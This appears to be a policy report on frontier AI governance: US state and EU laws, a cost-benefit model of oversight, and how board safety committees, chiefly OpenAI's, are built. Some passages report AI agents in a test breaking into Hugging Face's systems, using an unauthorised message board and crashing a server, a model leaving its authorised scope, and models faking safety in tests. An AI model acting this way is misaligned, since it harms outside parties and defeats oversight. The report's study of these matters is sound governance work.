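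SB 53 requires a large developer to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously. Its officers and directors must see these concerns and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for concerns that accuse them. This is the only specific task the statute gives directors, and it does not require a board safety committee or an internal audit function. A developer can write strong or weak governance into its framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking the framework in either case.

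New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Legislators then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records.

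The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and no longer mentions distilled models. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new statute. The act's operative provisions assign no duties to directors.

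Illinois adopted the same two tests in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and added a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's framework and transparency rules and assesses its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

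The audit sets Illinois apart, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 has almost the same wording as the Illinois law on an anonymous channel for staff, although the law firm presents the channel as an advance on California. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

| Law | Developers covered | Developers with heavier duties | Main governance duties | Start |
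|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million as well | Follow a framework that describes internal governance; show staff concerns to directors each quarter | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Follow a framework that describes internal governance | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | As in California, with a yearly independent audit | Disclosure filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
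| EU, AI Act with its Code of Practice | Presumed above 10^25 operations | No revenue class; duties vary with the model's risk | Allocate responsibility for risk and describe the allocation in the framework | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The EU also starts from computing power, but its threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected this to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They advised the European Commission to update the threshold, consider other measures, such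 as capability, and give developers a fast way to contest the presumption.

The American threshold will have the same problem later. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of companies above the threshold will grow more slowly, because one company can train several of these models.

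Once a developer is covered, the EU's code grades the developer's duties by risk. Each signatory defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and states how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues say the depth of scrutiny and detail of paperwork should be proportionate to the risk. They also require the company to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if a near miss or a change in a model's capabilities casts doubt on whether the framework is adequate. The reassessment must list each time the company broke its own rules and explain why. The EU's AI Office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of each update, whereas the version Californians see may omit trade secrets and security details.

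Commitment 8 of the code requires the framework to describe who is responsible for the company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It also includes the duty to have someone check the company's risk management and report to the board, and a measure promoting "a healthy risk culture". Among these laws and codes, it comes closest to a general rule about how a developer should organise its oversight. It is useful even to an outsider with no view on the best structure, because if a company misses a dangerous capability, the AI Office can find out whose job it was to look for it and whether that person also ran the product.

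Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", can comply in simplified ways where this is proportionate. The code's example is an exemption from some reporting commitments, though exempt companies may still report voluntarily. Signing the code is optional, but companies must meet the Act's duties either way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can use its enforcement powers, including demands for information, access to models and recalls.

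All four regimes use computing power because it is practical for companies and officials to use. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to favour ones that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue meets all three criteria well, and planned computing power meets them fairly well. A capability test meets them poorly, because nobody can test a model before it exists and few people can repeat the test afterwards. Revenue and computing power therefore suit a statute better than a capability test does, though they measure danger less directly.

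### Four invented developers

An invented example shows how much this distance matters. Birch sells access to a model that can break into well-defended networks. Cedar is an established software company whose weak general-purpose model mostly answers questions about accounting. Rowan has sixty employees and trained its model cheaply on the output of a larger one. Rowan's model can hack as well as Birch's, and the company plans to publish the weights. Hazel spent its investors' money on an enormous training run that produced a mediocre model.

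| Developer | Revenue last year | Operations used in training | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | $20 billion | 4 × 10^26 | High |
| Cedar | $3 billion | 5 × 10^25 | Low |
| Rowan | $40 million | 3 × 10^25 | High |
| Hazel | $15 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | Low |

A regulator has a strict oversight design and a lighter one, and wants to impose the strict design only on Birch and Rowan. A threshold of $500 million in revenue would cover Birch and Cedar, making two errors because it includes Cedar unnecessarily and misses Rowan. A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Birch and Hazel, also making two errors because it includes Hazel unnecessarily and misses Rowan. The American states impose their heavier duties only on companies that meet both tests, so they would cover only Birch and make one error. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cover all four companies, including Cedar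 and Hazel, which don't need the strict design.

Sorting by tested capability makes no errors here, but only because the example assumes that hacking ability is the sole danger and that the test detects it. If the evaluator had only three days to test Rowan's model and missed its hacking ability, the capability rule would also make one error.

The states' combined rule makes fewer errors than the EU's line, one against two. But the states' error leaves a dangerous company alone, while both of the EU's errors only waste money.

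### When stricter oversight is worth its cost

The two kinds of error can be compared with a short calculation. Let p be the chance that a developer is high-risk, C the extra cost of the stricter design, and H the expected harm that the design would avert at a high-risk developer. Someone pays C whatever the developer turns out to be. The design averts H if the developer is high-risk and, for simplicity, nothing if it is not. The expected gain is therefore

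p × H − C

and the stricter design is worth its cost when

p > C / H

C should include the auditors' fees and everything else that society gives up, such as earlier access to a useful product or a competitor that closes. To estimate H, suppose a high-risk developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and the stricter design would halve that chance. H is then 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. If the design costs $5 million a year, the break-even chance is 5 per cent, and the regulator should impose the design on any developer that it thinks is more likely than that to be high-risk.

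In the example, imposing the duties on a low-risk company wastes $5 million. Missing a high-risk company loses $95 million, which is the harm the duties would have averted minus the cost saved by not imposing them. Sorting companies by revenue alone or by 10^26 operations alone therefore costs $100 million. The states' combined rule costs $95 million, and the EU's line costs $10 million even though it makes more errors than the combined rule.

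A test can improve a regulator's estimate of a developer's risk. Suppose that one developer in ten is high-risk, and that a test flags 80 per cent of the high-risk developers and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 developers, it would flag 80 that are high-risk and 90 that are not, so a flagged developer has a 47 per cent chance of being high-risk. It would clear 20 that are high-risk and 810 that are not, so a cleared developer has a 2.4 per cent chance. That is below the break-even point of 5 per cent, so the lighter design is enough for a cleared developer. A single clean result should count for less when the possible damage is greater. If the damage were $50 billion, the break-even point would fall to 1 per cent, and a developer that passed the test would still need the stricter design.

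These figures are invented, and nobody has good data on how often AI developers cause catastrophes. The formula is still useful because it shows how wrong an estimate must be before the decision changes. For the flagged company, the stricter design would still be worthwhile even if H were nine times too high.

The break-even point also differs between oversight bodies at the same company. If a developer never releases its best model, H is close to zero for a committee that can only veto releases, but it may be large for an internal auditor who checks how staff use the model. C also rises when evaluators are scarce, because those testing Hazel's mediocre model are unavailable to test Rowan's.

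Rowan's own calculation differs because most of the damage would fall on other people. If the company expected to bear a tenth of it, averting the harm would be worth only $10 million to Rowan, which would then want the stricter design only if it thought it was more likely than not to be dangerous. Penalties could narrow the gap, but SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, a fifth of what the design costs in this example. New York's original limit of $10 million for a first violation would have exceeded that cost, although a company would also consider how likely it is to be caught.

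### Small companies with dangerous models

Rowan falls outside all three state laws because it trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations. If it had used more, it would have to publish the short report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or an anonymous channel for its staff. The main penalty clauses in all three states name only large frontier developers, so it isn't clear what would happen if Rowan ignored those duties.

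A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model also seems to fall outside the California and New York laws. Both laws count the computing power that the company itself used, and fine-tuning takes only a small part of what the original training took. The adapted model could be as capable as the original but have fewer safeguards.

California's legislature saw part of the problem. In the findings at the start of SB 53, it said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that this might require another law. But a small company need not be behind the frontier in the ability that matters. Rowan's model may be worse than Birch's at law, medicine and poetry and still be just as good at breaking into a hospital's computers.

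Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI start-up can pay for oversight, since investors often fund one for years before it has many customers. This weakens the usual objection to covering such companies, which is that they cannot afford full oversight. Klein's observation about the relative cost of compliance does apply in the example, where $5 million a year is 12.5 per cent of Rowan's revenue and 0.025 per cent of Birch's. But New York's original spending test better reflected what a developer can pay. A company that has spent $100 million on computing would add only 5 per cent to that bill by paying for the stricter design.

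The objection is much stronger for distilled models. At the $5 million point where New York's first version would have begun to cover them, the same oversight would double the cost, and some companies could not pay that. However, this is an argument about who should pay, because the oversight prevents just as much harm when the company has less money. A chemical plant that cannot afford safety valves is not allowed to run without them, and by the same reasoning Rowan could keep its weights private until it had paid for a proper test.

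A cheaper design may also provide most of the benefit. Suppose that $1 million buys a thorough outside evaluation before release and gives one independent director the full results, and that this averts $70 million of the $100 million. The remaining $4 million pays for continuous auditing and a larger committee, which avert the other $30 million. The first step is worth taking when the chance of high risk exceeds 1.4 per cent (1/70), and the second when it exceeds about 13 per cent (4/30). Almost every company near the frontier might need the first step, while only the more dangerous ones need the second. Rowan would need both, but if it can raise only $1 million, it should spend the money on the evaluation.

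Other companies could help pay for tests at small developers. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and a similar levy could fund these tests. Large developers would object to subsidising a competitor, though they could also be harmed if that competitor's model causes a disaster. Samwald and colleagues encourage developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which would make each test cheaper.

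The EU's simplified routes are sensible if they reduce paperwork and keep the tests unchanged. Rowan could reasonably submit a ten-page report where Birch submits two hundred pages. But a regulator that excused Rowan from testing because of its size would give up tests at one of the two companies in the example where they are most useful.

The regulator first has to identify Rowan. It could use a low threshold for computing power only to decide who gets tested, and let the test results decide who gets the stricter design. In the example, a threshold of 10^25 operations would send all four companies to an outside evaluator. At $500,000 each, the tests would cost $2 million, compared with the $10 million wasted by imposing the full design on Cedar and Hazel. Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests, or Rowan could clear itself. A distilled model trained with fewer than 10^25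 operations would still escape testing unless the law covered distillation separately, as New York's did before the amendment.

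## Board safety committees: members, powers and information

When a test shows that a model is dangerous, someone at the company needs the authority, information and time to act on the result. A board safety committee can have all three or none, depending on how the board sets it up. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out the main design choices for an ethics board in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They define an ethics board as any group that exists to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation, so its members need not be directors, but most of the options also apply to committees of directors. They think no single design suits every company and make few firm recommendations. A developer's risk profile can help its board choose between the options.

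### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has the best-documented safety committee. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that OpenAI announced the first version in May 2024, after disbanding the team that worked on the existential dangers of AI. That version could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. In September 2024, after a 90-day review, OpenAI replaced it with an independent committee of the board. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the new committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general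 counsel of Sony.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. California's attorney general, who supervises charities with assets in the state, agreed not to object to the plan in return for a list of promises. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. The company must give the committee, by contract, an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model meets all the company's own thresholds. Its members may consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions, and the same rule applies to the company's directors on safety matters.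 The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

These terms go well beyond ordinary company law. Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally weigh the public benefit against stockholders' financial interests, but OpenAI's directors must leave those interests out of safety decisions. The committee's power to halt a model even if it meets the thresholds is just as important, because OpenAI writes the thresholds itself. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

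The committee appears to have used its power. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that the public does not know when or why the delays happened. The delays may predate 2026, or even the memorandum, since the committee could already delay releases in 2024.

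OpenAI also decided in September 2026 not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers. Neither article mentions the committee, so they don't show that it used its powers. A committee that has issued few formal vetoes may be weak, or managers may hold back doubtful models because they expect it to refuse them. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published how often the committee had objected and what happened next.

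Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee that same month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Because he has said this publicly, he is unlikely to approve a release just to avoid disagreement. He also asked the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify, which is hard to do with a committee that works mostly in private.

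### Members and their time

Most of the ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at had between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can handle more cases and bring in more points of view, but smaller ones agree more easily, and the supply of qualified people is limited. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that boards with more cases should have more members. A committee of directors has to be smaller because its members come from the company's board, which at Anthropic, for example, has only seven seats. Three to five members is probably realistic.

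The time committee members can give matters more than their number. Schuett and colleagues distinguish full-time members, part-time members who work 15 to 20 hours a week, and members who give an hour or two. Five directors who each give two hours a week provide ten hours, a quarter of a full-time job. Some ethics boards have given even less time. The one at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had two official meetings a year, and an advisory council at Google planned four.

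Two or four meetings a year would be far too few for a developer that uses powerful models internally. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board since 12 May, so the whole episode would have fallen between the meetings of a committee that met in early May and early August. Such a developer needs a committee that meets every month and can convene itself within a day. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if it can hold special meetings only at the company's request.

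A company like Rowan, the invented start-up that publishes its weights, may face only one or two big decisions a year. Its committee could meet rarely, but the members would need several clear days before each publication to read the test results and ask for more tests. Cedar, the invented company with the weak accounting model, could add safety to an existing committee's agenda.

### Independence from whom

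The usual definition of an independent director excludes employees, managers and anyone with a relationship that could affect their judgement. The California Attorney General accepted that the board of OpenAI's commercial company would decide which relationships count for its own directors. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both of OpenAI's boards, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A customer may want a safe product but may also want the next model soon.

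The memorandum sets a stricter and clearer test for the safety committee's chair, who may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, a second director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a parallel condition from Delaware's attorney general. Christiano seems to be this second director, since he serves on the nonprofit's board and is only a non-voting observer on the company's. California's text specifies a "current" director, which he was not when OpenAI signed it, so he fits Delaware's wording better. The committee's remaining members can still sit on both boards.

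A committee's independence also depends on how members join and leave. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special group should choose the first members, who should then choose their own successors. Members should be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for disagreeing with a decision. These rules protect the committee from the managers but make a bad committee hard to replace. Schuett and colleagues leave open who should oversee a powerful ethics board, but suggest that a central body might do it.

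Which ties should disqualify someone from the safety committee depends on where the commercial pressure comes from. At a start-up with six months of cash, an investor's representative should not sit on the committee, because a delayed launch could wipe out the investment. At a company whose founder controls the votes, the founder should not choose the members. At a laboratory inside a conglomerate, at least one member should have no role at the parent company, because a director of the parent may have no ties to the laboratory's managers but still care a great deal about the revenue from its next model.

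Independence distances a committee from the company's daily work. According to Schuett and colleagues, insiders find it easier to get information and understand how the company operates, but senior managers can disband an internal group and its members may fear for their jobs. That distance is worth accepting where a mistake could hurt many people. At Cedar, though, a group of senior employees who report to the board might do a good job.

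### Can outside directors judge the evidence?

The most serious objection to these committees is that their members will not understand what they read. Suppose Birch's safety team reports that a new model failed to break into a test network. A retired executive may be unable to tell whether the model is harmless or the test was weak. Schuett and colleagues partly agree, saying that reviewing a company's risk management takes very specific expertise, which most members of an ethics board would lack, and more time than a part-time board may have. The Sarbanes-Oxley results also suggest that outside directors can do harm where information is hard to get.

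Directors can look for weak points in a safety test without repeating it. They can ask how many days the evaluators had, whether anyone on the safety team disagreed, and whether managers shortened the test after a rival announced a launch. These questions require persistence more than technical knowledge, but they would not catch everything. Schuett and colleagues mention the possibility that a future model might only pretend to be safe during tests, and a director who had never heard of this would not think to ask about it.

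A committee can also include experts, as OpenAI's does. If there is only one expert, the other members may vote the same way, which leaves one person in charge of the decision. Two experts who are willing to disagree in front of the others are much more useful, but they are hard to find, and many of them have probably worked for a developer or hope to.

Outside advisers can fill some of the gaps. Schuett and colleagues suggest hiring specialist firms or working with academics, but warn that the company may already use the same sources, in which case the committee would pay for advice the company already has. The committee should therefore choose an adviser who had no part in the original tests.

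The committee can also put the burden of proof on managers, holding a release until they have explained the evidence well enough. Its decision might still depend too much on how well they speak, so that it approves a release on weak evidence or delays one despite good evidence. But a needless delay usually loses the company some weeks of sales, while an open model with dangerous abilities stays in circulation permanently, so it is reasonable to put this burden on Rowan and not on Cedar.

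The objection is strongest against a committee of generalists who see only management's summary, and much weaker against one with two experts and its own adviser. Critics also have to say who would decide instead, because the executives, who understand the evidence better, gain from the release.

The expertise a safety committee needs depends on what the developer's models can do. A developer near a cyber threshold needs someone who has defended large networks, and one near a biological threshold needs someone who knows how laboratories work. A developer of open models benefits from someone who knows how easily others can train the safeguards away. A company with hundreds of millions of ordinary users may also need a member who understands how its products affect teenagers and other vulnerable people. Legal knowledge is useful on every committee, partly because the committee has to know the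 limits of its powers.

### Advice or authority

A committee that can only advise has to rely on persuasion, publicity and the threat of resignation. These may achieve little, as Axon's ethics board shows. In 2022, the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned in protest. The resignations attracted attention, but the company lost the people best placed to object to later plans. Schuett and colleagues think a board would probably be more effective if its decisions were binding, though they expect many companies to refuse to create such a board.

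They also show that a board outside the company can bind it by contract, which is how OpenAI's committee works. If the company ignores the outside board's decision, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. That may come too late to stop a launch, so the control OpenAI's nonprofit has over who sits on the company's board is an important second remedy.

A safety committee's power can depend on what happens if it does nothing. Suppose a committee of five needs four votes to act, and three members oppose a release. If the release goes ahead unless the committee blocks it, the three are one vote short of stopping it. If the release needs the committee's approval, the same three can stop it, because only two members would vote for it. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high majority can bias a board towards inaction, which is dangerous if releases go ahead by default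 but safe if they need approval.

A committee's authority over open-weight releases is useful only if it can approve them in advance. A developer that serves models from its own computers can withdraw one after launch, so its committee could leave minor updates to managers and keep the power to reverse them. At a developer with strong unreleased models, the committee's authority also has to cover training and internal use. An advisory committee is enough for a company like Cedar, as long as somebody checks each year that its models are still weak.

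OpenAI's arrangement is less clear about unreleased models. Under the memorandum, the committee can require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. Its oversight extends to development, so it may also be able to stop a training run or a dangerous test, but the text has no explicit provision for this. A power over releases would not have helped with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in a test. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract and the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, and to explain what it counts as a safety and security decision.

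OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, although the committee can review them and the board can reverse them. The memorandum gives the committee a considerably stronger power, the right of approval. An employee who read only the framework could reasonably think that the chief executive's approval was enough.

### What the committee must receive

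Managers can mislead a committee without lying. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may leave information out, send it late or bury it in a long document. They advise boards to combine and compare several sources. Reports from management may be too positive and those from whistleblowers too negative. The most objective information will probably come from internal auditors and outside reviewers.

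Kolter can attend every meeting of the OpenAI company's board and its committees. He receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, and any further safety information it gives the directors. This access is generous, but it covers only what the board sees, so the chair won't hear about a problem that managers don't report to the directors. The framework lets the committee demand reports from the leadership, but its members first have to suspect there is something to ask about.

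Much happened at that level in the months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' message board as early as May, according to Not For Private Gain. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the cyber test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

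A committee therefore needs some reports that do not depend on a manager's judgement. The board can list the events that trigger one, such as a model leaving its test environment, a model crossing a capability threshold, a test being cut short, or a manager overruling the safety team. Whoever discovers the event would have to tell the committee directly within a day or two. The list should be short, because some of these reports would be trivial and a committee that received fifty a week would stop reading them.

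The main hazard in the developer's risk profile should determine what regular reports cover and when the committee receives them. Rowan's committee needs its report each time before the company publishes weights, while Birch's should hear every month about misuse and how quickly the company responded. In each case, members should get the full evaluation as well as the summary, and should be able to speak with the evaluators without managers in the room.

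### Staff and money

Directors with a combined ten hours a week cannot read hundreds of pages of test results, so they need someone to read for them. Axon's board got research and administrative help from an outside group, the Policing Project. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, had a budget of $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues wrote. Meta paid this into a trust several years in advance, which made it harder to use funding as leverage.

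Under a similar promise, OpenAI must supply its nonprofit with the staff, technology and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people for its charitable work. The committee may well get help from OpenAI's own employees. They know the systems, but their careers depend on the managers whose decisions they would be checking.

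A high-risk developer of Birch's size should let its committee hire two or three technical staff who report to the chair and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. Their pay would be small relative to Birch's $20 billion in revenue. Rowan has sixty employees and might struggle to keep even one such person busy, so its committee would do better with a fixed budget for outside evaluations. The committee should control this money before any dispute begins, because if it has to ask the chief executive to fund a second test, it may not get one. Cedar's committee does not need its own staff.

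### What other developers have promised

Few developers have described such a committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, which were based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

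The median score on risk governance, one of the study's four areas, was 20 per cent. Anthropic came first with 49, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38, OpenAI with 35, Microsoft with 25, Nvidia with 23 and Amazon with 21. The Korean company Naver scored 18, xAI 16, Meta 15, Google DeepMind 12, Magic 10 and Cohere 7. A company that copied the best score on every criterion would reach 75 per cent, which is 55 points above the median and the largest such gap in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the practices already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, but that AI companies have not adopted them.

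OpenAI and Naver each scored 90 per cent for having a board committee that oversees risk. Anthropic scored 25, and the other nine companies 10 or less. The developers that later signed the White House accord had made very different promises:

| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
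| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Some of the best scores came from other companies. G42 earned 90 per cent both for a risk committee of senior managers and for yearly external audits, and OpenAI earned 90 per cent for its internal safety advisory group. Microsoft had the highest score for internal audit, at 50 per cent. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but they were much less specific about who could challenge the decision.

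These scores measure written commitments, not practice, so they would underrate a careful company that publishes little and could overrate a careless one that promises a lot. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The study also records whether a company promises a process, not how good the process is. Naver's 90 per cent rests on a statement that the board or its risk management committee makes the final decisions, which doesn't show whether the members understand AI. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, a possible conflict of interest that the study discloses, and G42's high marks help raise the 75 per cent figure.

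The scores are also becoming outdated. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI's 90 per cent is based on its framework, not on the stronger powers in the memorandum. The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 AI Safety Index ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher overall. The index covers safety practices well beyond the frameworks, so the two ratings measure different things.

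The other signatories' frameworks show roughly who handles safety. Anthropic's board approved changes to the company's policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the policy named no committee for this work. The chief executive and a senior safety officer made the final decision on a release. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026 did not settle whether they had to defer to the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to do so.

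Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that dealt with safety, but a 2025 revision replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Meta's refers to a leadership team, and Nvidia's to teams with the authority to intervene. Neither these companies nor xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, set out a clear role for a board committee. A low score does not prove that no director is responsible, because a committee's charter can give it a job that the safety framework leaves out. But employees and regulators could not tell from the framework which director to contact.

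The signatories could most quickly provide the board committee they promised in the accord by giving the work to an existing audit committee. Its members are probably already independent of management, and they know how to question an auditor. But most audit committees spend their time on financial accounts. To oversee frontier models, they would still need members with technical expertise, a short list of events that managers must report, and clear authority to stop a release.

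## Who appoints and controls the board

A safety committee with clear authority to stop a release can do so only as long as its members keep their seats and the board leaves that authority in place. Suppose the safety committee at Birch, the invented company with the dangerous model, refuses a release. The board can appoint new members to the committee or take back the power it delegated. If the board supports the refusal, whoever elects the directors can replace enough of them to reverse the decision. Replacing them may be unnecessary, because directors who expect to lose their seats over a refusal may approve the release.

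Replacing directors takes time and attracts attention, so even a committee whose members are eventually replaced can delay a launch and force the company to explain itself. Lasting protection depends on who has the votes to appoint and remove directors, which varies greatly among frontier developers.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The main test of a board's power at a frontier developer came at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and investors could not vote its directors out. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Investors also pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman was back four days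 after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody outvoted it. It gave way because the company could have lost almost everyone who knew how to build its models. The right to appoint and remove executives does not oblige employees to stay, and control of a company gives a nonprofit very little power if the staff leave.

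People still disagree about why the board acted. An independent review found that the reason was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Gioino, however, mentions reports that safety was part of the reason, and Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom she interviewed, thinks the directors doubted that Altman could lead a safe OpenAI. These accounts may overlap, since a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust what its chief executive tells it. But if the review is right, the episode shows that a board can lose a fight over the chief executive even when the law is on its side, not what happens when a board blocks a dangerous model.

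A board that expects such a fight needs both evidence it can show the staff and a successor the staff would accept. Refusing a release may be easier, because employees lose much less from a delayed model than from the collapse of their company. OpenAI's safety committee met no resistance when it delayed releases, according to its chair.

### Four arrangements

A frontier developer's ownership determines how much protection its directors have. The table shows what directors could do if most of them put safety first.

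| Arrangement | Who appoints directors | Who can remove them | What a safety-minded majority could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control (OpenAI) | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | Dismiss the chief executive and refuse investors' demands, if the Foundation agrees |
| Trust with a board majority (Anthropic) | The trust appoints four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three | The trust removes its own four; the founders' votes decide on the others | Dismiss the chief executive and resist investors, unless someone overrules the trust |
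| Founder voting control (Meta, SpaceX) | In practice, the founder | In practice, the founder | Dismiss the founder as chief executive until he replaces them; resist other investors with his support |
| Unit of a larger company (Google DeepMind) | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet's shareholders | Replace executives throughout the group, if the majority is on Alphabet's board; a majority inside the unit can only object or resign |

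### OpenAI and its nonprofit

Since the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has held 26 per cent of the company. But it can appoint and remove every director, so the owners of the other 74 per cent can't vote out a board that delays a profitable model. The Foundation has no shareholders of its own. Investors can still refuse to put in more money, and Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if trouble selling shares to the public led OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

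The stake gives the Foundation a financial interest in the company it controls. If a delay took $10 billion off OpenAI's value, the Foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charity. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she thought it would be hard for directors who serve on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

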